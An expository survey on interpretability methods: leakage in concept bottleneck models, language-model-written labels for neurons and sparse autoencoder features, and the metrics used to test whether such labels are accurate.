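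Training the first stage separately does not prevent leakage. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to score handwritten digits for two concepts, "is 4" and "is 5", on a collection that contained no 4s or 5s. A second network then used the two scores to decide whether each digit was odd or even. The true concept labels are useless for this because they are "no" for every image, yet the second network was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It could do this because the scores are graded and depend on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", a distance that differs between, say, a 9 and a 0. Anyone who took the concept names literally would wrongly conclude that the second network relied on whether each digit was a 4 or a 5.

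Accuracy figures do not reveal leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compared two models that both had essentially perfect concept and task accuracy on pictures of simple shapes. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model lost nothing. The other fell 67 percentage points below the accuracy that true concepts could support. To measure leakage directly, they compare the predicted score *ĉ* with the true concept *c*:

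leakage = max(0, [*I*(*ĉ*, *y*) − *I*(*c*, *y*)] / *H*(*y*))

Here *H*(*y*) is the uncertainty about the answer, and *I* is how much of it a concept removes. If knowing whether pedals are present removes 20% of the uncertainty and the "pedals" score removes 35%, the leakage is 0.15. Across eight datasets, the leakage averaged over all concepts correlated with the accuracy models lost under correction, with coefficients between 0.49 and 0.84.

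In another test, *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. The shuffled labels carry no information about the image or the answer, so any accuracy above chance must come from something other than the labels.

A model can have a low leakage score without using its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one design scored close to zero because it predicts the answer directly from the image instead of from its concepts.

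### Remedies, and an argument for leakage

Mahinpei and colleagues tried adding unlabelled numbers to the bottleneck to hold whatever the named concepts missed, and tried making the concept scores uncorrelated, but neither stopped the leakage. Parisini and colleagues found that a larger λ reduces the leakage but does not eliminate it.

Rounding every score to yes or no is much more effective, because it removes the difference between 0.6 and 0.9. How much accuracy this loses depends on the list of concepts. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri et al., 2026) compared six designs and found almost no leakage in those with yes/no concepts. But on a collection with only 40 concepts for 158 classes, the yes/no models identified 9–10% of images correctly, compared with 71–75% for models with graded scores and 77% for an ordinary network. A classifier given the true yes/no concepts reached only about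 12%. The graded models must therefore have got most of their accuracy from information that the concept names do not describe, even though they predicted 98–99% of the concepts correctly.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because concept lists are rarely complete, and a model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. Espinosa Zarlenga considers leakage benign if the extra information is kept apart from the part of the score that a correction overwrites. To encourage this separation, he adds a third loss, which penalises wrong answers when every concept has its true value. A bird model with 22 named concepts and 500 unlabelled numbers reached 73.3% accuracy this way, while a model with the same concepts and minimal leakage reached 47.6%. Corrections still improved the leaky model's answers.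 The two models shared an average of 4.3 of their five heaviest weights for each species, compared with 2.0 without the added loss.

This is a good answer to the worry that leakage makes correction impossible, but it is less reassuring to someone who wants to know why the model gave an answer. In a yes/no bottleneck the named concepts fully account for every answer, whereas here 500 unnamed numbers also contribute. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanation is partial and considers it useful anyway.

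### The right concept from the wrong evidence

A network can also predict a concept correctly from parts of the input that don't show it. Margeloiu and colleagues mapped which pixels influenced a bird model's "leg colour" score, and none of them were on the bird's leg.

Koh and colleagues considered the original concept labels for the bird photographs too noisy, so they took a majority vote within each species and gave the result to every photograph of it. A network that recognises the species can therefore get every concept right without detecting any of them. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that the voted labels agree with the original ones in only about 82% of cases. When they trained classifiers on the original labels alone, the best identified 37.5% of the birds, although the accuracy reported for bottleneck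 models is commonly above 70%. The original labels contain mistakes, so 37.5% is not a strict limit on how well concepts alone can identify the birds, but the gap is large.

Much of the difference came from letting each concept score depend on the whole image. When Saralajew and colleagues restricted each score to a small patch, the accuracy of a classifier using the scores fell from 72% to 43%. Even then, the scores for wing and tail concepts often responded to the bird's head. If the "red wing" score tracks the head, a user who corrects it after inspecting the wing changes a value that the second stage uses as information about the head. The researchers tested whether the scores depend on the evidence a user would check, but they did not test the effect of corrections.

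Alshami and colleagues found the same weakness in all six designs, with much of the evidence for a concept falling outside the part of the image it names. One method of tracing the evidence placed 26–40% of it inside the named part for birds and 6–7% for a collection with smaller parts. A second method placed 53–68% and 8–10% inside, so the exact figures depend on the method, but both placed most of the evidence for small parts outside them. When one feature of a bird was swapped for another in edited pictures, the models detected the new feature only about a third of the time.

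### Concepts proposed and labelled by other models

Labelling every training image by hand is expensive, so developers increasingly use other models to do it. A language model proposes concepts that could distinguish the classes, and an image-text model marks which images have them. Some systems repeat the first step. *Self-Evolving Visual Concept Library using Vision-Language Critics* (2025) describes one in which a language model generates new concepts and keeps those that improve classification.

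Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, checked the labels of three such models against reference annotations. Precision is the share of assigned labels that are correct, and recall is the share of correct labels that the model finds. The best results were:

| Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 97% | 90% |
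| Celebrity faces | 69% | 67% |
| Computer-drawn shapes | 32% | 30% |

The researchers suspect that the drawn shapes did badly because they look unlike the images these models were trained on. A model trained on poor labels could still give good answers. When predicting a celebrity's gender from 39 other concepts, a bottleneck that learned its concepts from CLIP scored 0.99, while one trained on human labels scored 0.95. But the CLIP bottleneck's concepts scored only 0.41 for accuracy, compared with 0.75 for the one trained on human labels (1 would be perfect).

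Researchers have adapted the design to text. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025) describes Text Bottleneck Models, in which GPT-4 infers the concepts without human labels. The paper's own classifier, for hate speech and replies to it, uses adjectives as concepts because language models can readily judge whether an adjective fits a text. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) learns concepts at several layers of a language model instead of using a fixed list, so someone has to work out afterwards what the concepts are. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) also avoids a fixed list, but for images. A multimodal model writes several captions for each image, and a text classifier predicts the answer from them.

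The largest version so far is Steerling-8B, a Guide Labs language model that fills in masked words. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, extracted tags from millions of documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts and trained a program to label over a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) with them. Near the end of the model, a concept module splits the activation into a sum of named concepts and an unnamed remainder. Each concept therefore adds an exact amount to the score of every possible next token, and users can strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model.

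Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models. Those models had 2 to 16 times as much training compute, so the gap can't be attributed to the concepts alone. For a better comparison, the researchers trained smaller models with and without the concept module, across a thousandfold range of compute. The module made performance slightly worse, but this effect did not grow with scale, and larger models predicted their concepts more accurately.

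If these results hold at the size of the leading models, accuracy will no longer be a strong argument against building concepts in. But the exact sums still depend on the labelling program. If it consistently labels sentences that are merely rude as "sarcasm", the model will learn a rudeness concept called "sarcasm", and a user who suppresses it will get text that is more polite but still sarcastic.

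## Labels written by a language model

A program that chooses labels from a list cannot name a concept missing from the list, so Mu and Andreas had to name their vertical-rail neuron by hand. A second model can instead write the label in free text. Researchers did this first for image networks and then for language models.

### MILAN

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced MILAN, which describes neurons in image networks. For each neuron, MILAN takes the 15 images that produce the highest activations and keeps only the active regions. A captioning model then writes a phrase describing what those regions have in common.

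Existing caption collections describe one whole image at a time, so the researchers made their own. They took about 20,000 neurons from seven networks, showed each neuron's regions to three people and asked what the regions shared. From the resulting 60,000 descriptions, MILAN learns two probabilities. One, *p*(*d* | *E*), is the probability that a person would write the description *d* for the regions *E*. The other, *p*(*d*), is the probability that a person would write *d* for any neuron at all. MILAN drafts 50 descriptions with a high *p*(*d* | *E*) and keeps the one with the highest value of

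log *p*(*d* | *E*) − 0.2 log *p*(*d*).

As in CLIP-Dissect, the second term lowers the score of phrases that would suit many neurons. One neuron in a scene classifier responds to grass, but only near animals. Suppose people would write "grass" for its regions with probability 0.05 and for those of a neuron picked at random with probability 0.02, which gives a score of −2.21. If the probabilities for "grass near animals" are 0.04 and 0.0004, the more specific phrase scores higher, at −1.65.

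MILAN's labels agreed with human descriptions better than Network Dissection's did (0.35 against 0.25 on a measure of similar meaning) on a network whose neurons MILAN had not seen in training. It also made odd mistakes, such as describing brass instruments as noodle dishes. Hernandez and colleagues called this comparison a sanity check, not evidence that the labels were reliable. MILAN's free-text labels could name more things than Network Dissection's, but the two methods did about equally well when Ji and colleagues later generated pictures from the labels. The pictures from MILAN's labels activated the corresponding neurons 46% of the time. MILAN also depends on its collection of human descriptions, which, as *CoSy* (2024) points out, limits its use on other kinds of tasks.

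### Explain, simulate, score

By 2023, GPT-4 could describe what a set of texts had in common without special training. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used it to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller language model. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, describe the procedure:

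1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and keep the 20 that activate the neuron most strongly.
2. Show GPT-4 these texts with the neuron's activation on each token, rescaled to run from 0 to 10, and ask for a short label.
3. Give the label and a text to a second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, and have it predict the activation on each token without seeing the real ones.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and real activations. This is the simulation score.

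The simulator gives a probability to each whole number from 0 to 10, and the prediction is their weighted average. If it considers 2 and 4 equally likely, for example, the prediction is 3. With *aₜ* for the real activation on token *t*, *sₜ* for the simulated one, and *ā* and *s̄* for their averages, the score is

*r* = Σ(*aₜ* − *ā*)(*sₜ* − *s̄*) / √[Σ(*aₜ* − *ā*)² × Σ(*sₜ* − *s̄*)²].

Suppose a neuron has two candidate labels, and the test text is "My bike has a flat tyre".

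| Token | Real activation | Predicted from "wheels and things with wheels" | Predicted from "vehicles" |
|---|---|---|---|
| My | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bike | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| has | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| flat | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| tyre | 8 | 3 | 0 |

The real activations average 3 and the first set of predictions averages 2, so the first label scores 60 / √(78 × 66), or 0.84. The second label gives no reason to expect activity on "tyre" and scores 30 / √(78 × 30), or 0.62. A perfect prediction would score 1 and an unrelated one about 0. Halving every prediction would leave the score unchanged, so the score measures whether a label predicts where a neuron is more active, not how active it is.

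GPT-4 labelled all 307,200 neurons, and OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 of the labels, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8. The vast majority scored poorly, and people still wrote better labels than GPT-4. Most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) found high error rates even among the labels with the highest confidence scores.

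Labeling directions instead of single neurons raised scores much more than changing the labels did. Bills and colleagues started with a random direction in one layer, had GPT-4 label it, turned the direction slightly so that its activations fitted the simulator's predictions better, and repeated these steps. In layer 10, the directions they found scored 0.718 on average, while the neurons scored 0.147. Some of this gain is automatic, because the procedure looks for directions that fit a label, whether or not the network uses them. Still, the result suggested that labeling single neurons was a large part of why scores were low.

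### Labelling sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder also finds directions, but without using labels. The 2023 method works essentially unchanged on the autoencoder's features. According to Feldhus and Kopf, researchers soon moved from neurons to features because of polysemanticity.

Suppose a neuron responds to both wheels and fur. Its top 20 texts are about bicycles and cats, so a short label has to leave out one group or be as vague as "physical things". A sparse autoencoder is meant to have one feature for wheels and another for fur, so that each feature's top texts share a single property that a short label can describe. The features do not always separate this cleanly, and later tests found that their labels often predicted activations less well than labels for neurons did.

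### Where written labels go wrong

Bills and colleagues noticed early on that GPT-4's labels were often too broad. EleutherAI, a research group that builds tools for labelling features, gives the example of a feature that activates on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "stop" is too broad, and "stop after don't" is too narrow because it leaves out "won't". The simulation score does little to penalise the broad label, because a simulator that predicts activity on every "stop" can still achieve a high correlation. If most of the test texts activate the feature strongly, they will contain few examples of "stop" in other contexts, where the broad label would predict wrongly.

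Labels also depend on the model that writes them and on its instructions. Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their labels, has two labels for one feature in Llama 3.1 8B. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the label "databases and data collection". The label from OpenAI's o4-mini, which was given a different prompt, describes sentences that list what a resource contains. The first label would be more useful to someone searching for features about databases, but the second might be better for predicting when the feature activates.

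The same model can write both good and bad labels for one neuron. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, had a model write five labels for a single neuron, and the labels' simulation scores ranged from 0.01 to 0.86. The best label was a list of word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB". The worst was "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", which sounds reasonable but predicts almost nothing about the neuron's activity. Small changes to the prompt also affected label quality. Marking the active tokens with brackets gave better labels than printing a number beside every token, and asking the model to reason step by step made the labels worse.

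Most methods look only at a unit's very highest activations, as *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) notes. A label based on these may not describe the unit's weaker responses, which can still affect the model. Choi and colleagues found neurons labelled as biblical that were active on text unrelated to the Bible. Methods still rely on the highest activations because examining more texts takes more computation. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) describes a pipeline for models that read images and text, which labels each feature from at most five samples. The kind of evidence also matters. Adding heatmaps to show where the model was attending typically raised the pipeline's accuracy score by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

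### Labels from a unit's effect on the output

The 2023 method also bases its labels only on what activates a unit. Gur-Arieh and colleagues proposed two ways to write a label from the unit's effect on the model's output.

The first, vocabulary projection, uses the matrix *W* that turns the model's final activations into a score for every possible next token. If *v* is the unit's direction, the program computes

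*w* = *W* · LayerNorm(*v*),

where LayerNorm is the model's usual rescaling step. The largest entries of *w* belong to the tokens that the unit most promotes, and the smallest to those that it most suppresses. A language model reads 50 tokens from each end and writes a label. This takes one matrix multiplication and no example texts. The second method, token change, forces the unit's activation high on 32 short random texts and records which tokens' scores change the most. It is slower, but it measures an actual effect.

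The researchers tested the labels on both sides. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not, and the label passed if the first five produced a higher average activation. For the output test, a judge model read three sets of text, each written while a different unit was forced high, and had to pick the set that matched the label. Guessing would succeed 33% of the time. These are the pass rates for sparse autoencoder features in one part of Gemma 2 2B:

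| Evidence used to write the label | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|
| Texts that activate the feature most | 56.6% | 49.2% |
| Vocabulary projection | 50.1% | 56.5% |
| Token change | 44.7% | 54.9% |
| All three | 66.6% | 64.9% |

Labels from top texts did better on the input test, labels from vocabulary projection did better on the output test, and combining the two kinds of evidence did best on both. When the researchers compared the two kinds of label for 100 features, 41% of the pairs were similar and 13% had no clear connection. In the rest, the label from vocabulary projection was more general or described another aspect of the feature. All the labels had passed both tests, so two quite different labels can both be right about the same feature.

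Results varied widely between models. With all three kinds of evidence, 86% of labels for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct passed the input test, but only 36% of labels for sparse autoencoder features in Llama 3.1 8B did. Most features are inactive on most text, so five sentences written from a nearly correct label can easily all fail to activate the feature.

Output-side labels can also help with "dead" features, which no text in a collection activates. These made up as many as 29% of the features in some of Gemma 2's autoencoders. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts based on the tokens these features promote or suppress. The prompts activated 62% of the dead features sampled from one part of the model and 9% of those sampled from another. Most of the successful prompts contained only a start-of-text marker and a single token, so it is unclear whether ordinary text would activate these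 features. Vocabulary projection also works poorly for features that are hard to express in tokens, such as one that tracks position in a text.

### Several labels for one unit

Another way to handle a polysemantic unit is to give it several labels. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, sample 1,000 texts from the top 1% of a unit's activations, which covers more of its behaviour than the top 20. A program sorts the texts into five clusters by meaning, and Gemini 1.5 Pro labels each cluster. One GPT-2 XL neuron that the 2023 work had marked as possibly having a single meaning received labels about quantities, personal experiences, and the words "a" and "an" before nouns. If a unit has only one meaning, its five labels should be similar, as they were for one neuron where nearly all of them mentioned units of time.

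To test a label, the researchers generated texts that fitted it and estimated how likely such a text was to activate the unit more than an ordinary text. Chance level is 0.5. The last column shows the 2023 method for GPT-2 XL and the combined labels of Gur-Arieh and colleagues for the other models.

| Units | Best of PRISM's five labels | Average of the five | Single-label method |
|---|---|---|---|
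| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small autoencoder features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma autoencoder features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The 0.85 is partly a result of scoring the best of five labels, which will usually beat a single label. When Kopf and colleagues randomly swapped labels between GPT-2 XL neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65. The real labels scored clearly higher, so they do contain information about the neurons. But on average, a PRISM label scored no better than a label from the 2023 method, and a user who reads all five has no easy way to tell which ones to trust.

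Labels for neurons again scored higher than labels for autoencoder features, although the neurons and features came from different models. The five labels for each Gemma feature were the most alike, as one would expect if each feature had a single meaning, but they had the lowest scores. Apparently, a feature can look simple in the texts that activate it most and still be hard to describe accurately.

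### Training the explainer

If one model can write labels that score 0.01 and 0.86 for the same neuron, it makes sense to ask it for many labels and keep the best one. Choi and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write 50 labels for each of 2,000 neurons. They scored the labels with a small model they had trained as a simulator, then trained GPT-4o mini to write labels like the highest-scoring ones.

The trained explainer wrote 25 candidate labels for each of the 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the simulator again picked the best. These neurons can have positive or negative activations, so each received a separate label for each sign. One neuron's activations had opposite signs for places on the west and east coasts of the United States. The whole process cost about 4.6 cents per neuron.

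On 100 random neurons, the automatic labels had an average simulation score of 0.61. Labels by a human expert, who could see the scores and revise, averaged 0.55. The comparison favoured the automatic labels, because the explainer had 25 attempts per neuron and the expert made about three. The simulator had also been trained on labels written by a similar explainer. When a general-purpose model did the simulating instead, the automatic labels still scored higher, 0.38 to 0.34. By this measure, automatic labels were therefore at least as good as those of a careful person, which GPT-4's had not been a year earlier. Choi and colleagues warn that a trained simulator may learn to use cues in a label that mean nothing to a person, and then give high scores to labels that people find less clear.

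### Forming a hypothesis and testing it

MAIA, a 2024 system for image networks, labels neurons by running experiments. As Atkinson and Feucht describe it, a language model receives a question, such as what a certain neuron activates for, along with tools for finding the neuron's top images, generating new pictures and editing existing ones. It runs an experiment, checks the activations and chooses what to try next before settling on a label. For example, to test whether a neuron responds to cartons or to the cats sitting in them, it could try a picture of an empty carton. On artificial neurons whose correct labels were known, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's labels to MILAN's and slightly preferred them to labels written by people.

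MAIA needs a capable model to run it. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports that a first run with GPT-4o produced no label for about 10 neurons in one network and 20 in another. The other vision-language models tested could not run MAIA properly, because their code failed or they lost track of the images. MAIA is also expensive. According to *AnyBottle* (2026), it is impractical for an autoencoder with thousands of features but affordable for the handful that a small concept bottleneck keeps.

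Similar systems now exist for language models. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several agents to check labels for polysemantic neurons against the neurons' activations and revise them. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma and colleagues, 2025) improved labels by breaking each one into parts and refining it over successive rounds.

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, by Ji and colleagues, follows a fixed routine instead of letting an agent choose its experiments. It first skips neurons whose strongest responses do not stand out from their typical ones. For each remaining neuron, it crops the top 20 images to the active regions, sorts the crops into clusters and uses CLIP to choose two labels per cluster from a word list. An image generator then makes pictures of each label, and the label's activation rate is the share of those pictures that activate the neuron more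 strongly than 99% of ordinary images do. For one neuron, "small round beards" had a rate of 0.26 and "curly dense coat" had a rate of 0.98, so only the second was a good label. The labels come from a list, but the same test would work on free text.

The method's 86% average excludes every label with a below-average rate. Before those labels were discarded, the average was 73%, which is the fairer figure to compare with CLIP-Dissect's 58%. Discarding bad labels is still useful to someone who would rather have no label than a wrong one. However, the test is limited by the quality of the image generator. On a network that classifies satellite images, the rate after discarding fell to 75%, and the generated pictures looked quite unlike real aerial views. A low rate there could mean that the label is wrong or that the generator cannot draw what it describes.

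## Testing whether a label is true of the part it names

A language model can write a label for every neuron in a network, but the labels still have to be checked. The first widely used automatic check was the simulation score, which compares a neuron's real activations with those predicted from its label, but a wrong label can score well on it. Precision and recall are simpler quantities that help explain why, and most later tests measure one or both.

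### Precision and recall

A label's precision is the share of the inputs fitting the label that activate the unit, and it is low when the label is too broad. Its recall is the share of the inputs activating the unit that fit the label, and it is low when the label is too narrow. The F1 score combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is high only if both are high.

Suppose a unit activates on 1,000 photographs out of 100,000. The 20 that activate it most strongly all show bicycles on a street, but most of the others show prams, wheelchairs or shopping trolleys.

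| Label | Photographs that fit | Of these, photographs that activate the unit | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycles | 250 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Things with wheels | 1,200 | 950 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Outdoor scenes | 40,000 | 900 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.04 |

All three labels fit all of the top 20 photographs, so they would score equally on a test that used only those photographs. Most people would probably write "bicycles" after seeing them, but that label doesn't fit 80% of the photographs that activate the unit.

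### GPT-4's labels under a stricter test

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues measured the precision and recall of the labels GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 of the labels that were supposed to be the best, those with a simulation score of at least 0.8. They counted about 1,700 such labels, while OpenAI had reported just over 1,000.

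One observational test treats a label as a claim that the neuron activates on text that fits the label and on no other text. To measure precision, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the label and write a sentence around each, then recorded whether the neuron activated. To measure recall, they searched a large collection for text that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether that text fitted the label. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. One neuron labelled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and also in a sentence about Philadelphia.

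The average F1 score was 0.56, compared with zero when the researchers paired the labels with random neurons. GPT-4's labels therefore contain real information, but they miss half of the text that activates their neurons. Among these 300 labels, those with higher simulation scores did not have higher F1 scores (the correlation was −0.1), but the simulation scores ranged only from 0.8 to 1, which makes a correlation hard to detect.

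A wrong label can get a high simulation score because of how the score samples texts. The version Huang and colleagues examined used ten texts per neuron, five that activated it strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about every "2001", but this affects the score only if "2001" appears in one of the five random texts. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, and otherwise the label can get a perfect score.

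Vague wording also makes labels hard to test. More than 30% of GPT-4's labels contained the phrase "related to". The label "mentions of pizza and related food items" might cover all Italian food or only pizza ingredients, and its precision depends on which reading the tester chooses. Huang and colleagues left ambiguous sentences out of their tests, so vagueness probably didn't lower their figures much. They suggest that a programming language might be better than English for writing labels.

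Their interventional test checks whether the model uses a neuron as its label suggests. For a neuron labelled "years", the researchers could run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation. They would then run the model on "The year after 2023 is", replacing the neuron's activation with the recorded one. If the model takes the year from this neuron, it should answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, the neuron does not carry the year in a way that affects the answer.

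The researchers ran such swaps for numbers, verbs, locations and expressions of time, which together covered 27% of all the labels. On most tasks, swapping neurons chosen by their GPT-4 labels had about as much effect as swapping neurons chosen at random. For numbers, choosing by label worked better than choosing at random, but much worse than choosing the neurons whose activations best tracked the relevant words. The researchers found no task where changing a single neuron changed the answer as predicted, and even the best-chosen groups contained hundreds of neurons.

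Given this result, someone who used GPT-4's labels to decide which neurons to edit would usually do no better than chance. The labels may still correctly describe what activates each neuron, because GPT-4 had seen only the texts that activated it.

### Cheaper scores for millions of features

Sparse autoencoders can have millions of features, which makes simulation expensive. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced five other scores, now part of EleutherAI's open-source pipeline. A feature is inactive on almost all text, so four of the scores mainly test whether a label separates texts that activate the feature from texts that don't. The table compares these four with simulation. The costs are for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, except for embedding, which uses a much smaller one. Agreement is the rank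 correlation between a score and people's ratings of 81 labels.

| Score | Test | Agreement with people | Cost per 100,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | A model reads the label and picks the texts that activate the feature | 0.59 | $588 |
| Fuzzing | A model picks the texts in which the marked tokens are the active ones | 0.69 | $676 |
| Surprisal | The label should make activating texts easier for a model to predict | 0.34 | Not reported |
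| Embedding | The label's embedding should be closer to those of activating texts | 0.32 | About $50 |
| Simulation | A model predicts the activation on every token | 0.60 | $3,600 to $18,700 |

Detection does not require the label to identify the right token, and a label that identifies the token but not the context can still score well on fuzzing. Suppose a feature activates on "the", but only in sports reports. Given the label "the word 'the'", a model would do well at fuzzing because the active token is always "the", but badly at detection because nearly every text contains the word. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one score.

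For surprisal, let *x* be a text, *z* the label and *z*₀ a fixed placeholder label. The value of the label for that text is

log *p*(*x* | *z*) − log *p*(*x* | *z*₀),

and it should be higher for texts that activate the feature. The score is the probability that a random activating text has a higher value than a random non-activating one, a measure known as AUC. Surprisal agreed least with the other scores, and its developers think they could improve it. Embedding is cheap enough for a first sorting of good labels from bad ones.

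The fifth score, intervention scoring, covers the output side. The researchers have the model write text with the feature forced high and without, and calculate

*S* = average log *p*(*z* | text with the feature forced) − average log *p*(*z* | ordinary text),

where a second model supplies the probabilities. *S* is high if the forced text makes the label easier to guess. A strong enough push can make any model produce the same few words over and over, which are easy to label, so the researchers compare only interventions of equal strength. They measure strength by how far the push shifts the model's next-token probabilities.

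One feature in Gemma 2 9B had a detection score of only 0.6 and no simple description of the inputs that activate it, but forcing it to activate made the model write words about reputation. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. A low score on a test of a feature's inputs or its effect on outputs can therefore mean that the label should describe the other. Intervention scoring does not test what activates a feature.

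The choice of test texts matters as much as the choice of score. For each feature, Paulo and colleagues used 100 texts that activated it, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 that did not. Labels that a model wrote from only the strongest activations were concise and specific but did worse on weaker activations, a problem that a test on only the strongest activations would have missed. Labels written from texts across the whole range covered more but were sometimes too broad to be informative.

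Testing a label on equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts can also overstate its precision. Suppose that, using a label, a model correctly picks 90% of the activating texts and wrongly picks 1% of the others. In the test above, it picks 90 activating texts and one non-activating text, so its precision is about 99%. Now suppose the feature is active in one text out of 10,000, which is still more often than Paulo and colleagues estimate. In a million texts, the model picks 90 of the 100 activating texts and 9,999 of the others, so its precision is below 1%.

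Random non-activating texts are also easy to reject, so they may not expose a label that is only slightly too broad. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe newer tests that use hard negatives, inputs that resemble the activating ones but should not activate the feature. Other tests check whether a label fits unrelated features equally well.

Paulo and colleagues found that labels for sparse autoencoder features scored much higher than labels for neurons, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues and the PRISM study often found the reverse. Part of the difference may come from the test texts. Paulo and colleagues used existing text, while the other two studies generated texts from each label.

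A low score also doesn't show whether the unit has no simple meaning or has one that the labelling model missed. Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that such scores mix the quality of the label with the interpretability of the unit. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in scores to choices in the labelling and scoring pipeline, so scores from different pipelines are hard to compare.

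### Scores that stay high when a label gets worse

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested the scores used to evaluate labels. They showed that nearly all existing evaluations compare a unit's activation on each input with a record of whether the concept is present in that input. The evaluations differ in where that record comes from and in the formula used for the comparison. The researchers examined 18 formulas.

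The motivating example is a neuron that activates on pets, tested on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Label | Recall | Precision | Overlap (IoU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The label "animal" scores as high as "pet" on recall, and "dog" and "cat" score as high as "pet" on precision. Only the overlap score, which Network Dissection uses, ranks the correct label, "pet", above the others.

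They turned this into two checks. Each starts from the correct concept for a unit and the inputs that contain it. The missing-labels test removes the concept from a random half of those inputs, which makes it too narrow. The extra-labels test adds it to random other inputs until twice as many have it, which makes it too broad. A sound score should fall both times. The researchers ran the checks on real units from image and language models and on idealised units, and required the score to fall in more than 90% of cases. These are some of the results for real units:

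| Score | Fell when the concept became too narrow | Fell when the concept became too broad | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% | Fail |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | Fail |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | Fail |
| AUC | 95% | 59% | Fail |
| Difference in mean activation | 60% | 99% | Fail |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 88% | 60% | Fail |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99% | 100% | Pass |
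| F1 | 94% | 100% | Pass |
| Overlap (IoU) | 94% | 100% | Pass |

Cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve also passed. Eleven of the 18 formulas failed, and two gave mixed results.

Most failures involved rare concepts. Suppose a unit activates on ten inputs out of 10,000, and the correct concept is present in only those ten. Wrongly labelling ten more inputs as containing the concept halves the precision and lowers F1 from 1 to 0.67, but accuracy falls only from 100% to 99.9% and AUC from 1 to 0.9995. Accuracy barely changes because both sets of labels match the unit on thousands of inputs where it is inactive. For idealised units active on more than 10% of inputs, every formula except recall passed the extra-labels test. But sparse autoencoder features are designed to activate rarely, and researchers often report their detection and fuzzing scores as AUC.

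The checks also change how to read many earlier results. When people judge whether a label fits a neuron's top images, as they did for Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect, they measure only recall for the neuron's strongest activations. Tests that generate pictures or sentences from a label have the opposite bias. Every generated picture of a dog would activate the pet neuron, so "dog" would pass. The 86% activation rate that Ji and colleagues reported for their labels therefore doesn't rule out labels that are too narrow.

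Correlation passed when the researchers used all inputs, but it failed the extra-labels test when half the sample came from the strongest activations, which is how the simulation score is usually computed. Oikarinen and colleagues believe this explains why Huang and colleagues found low F1 scores for labels with very high simulation scores.

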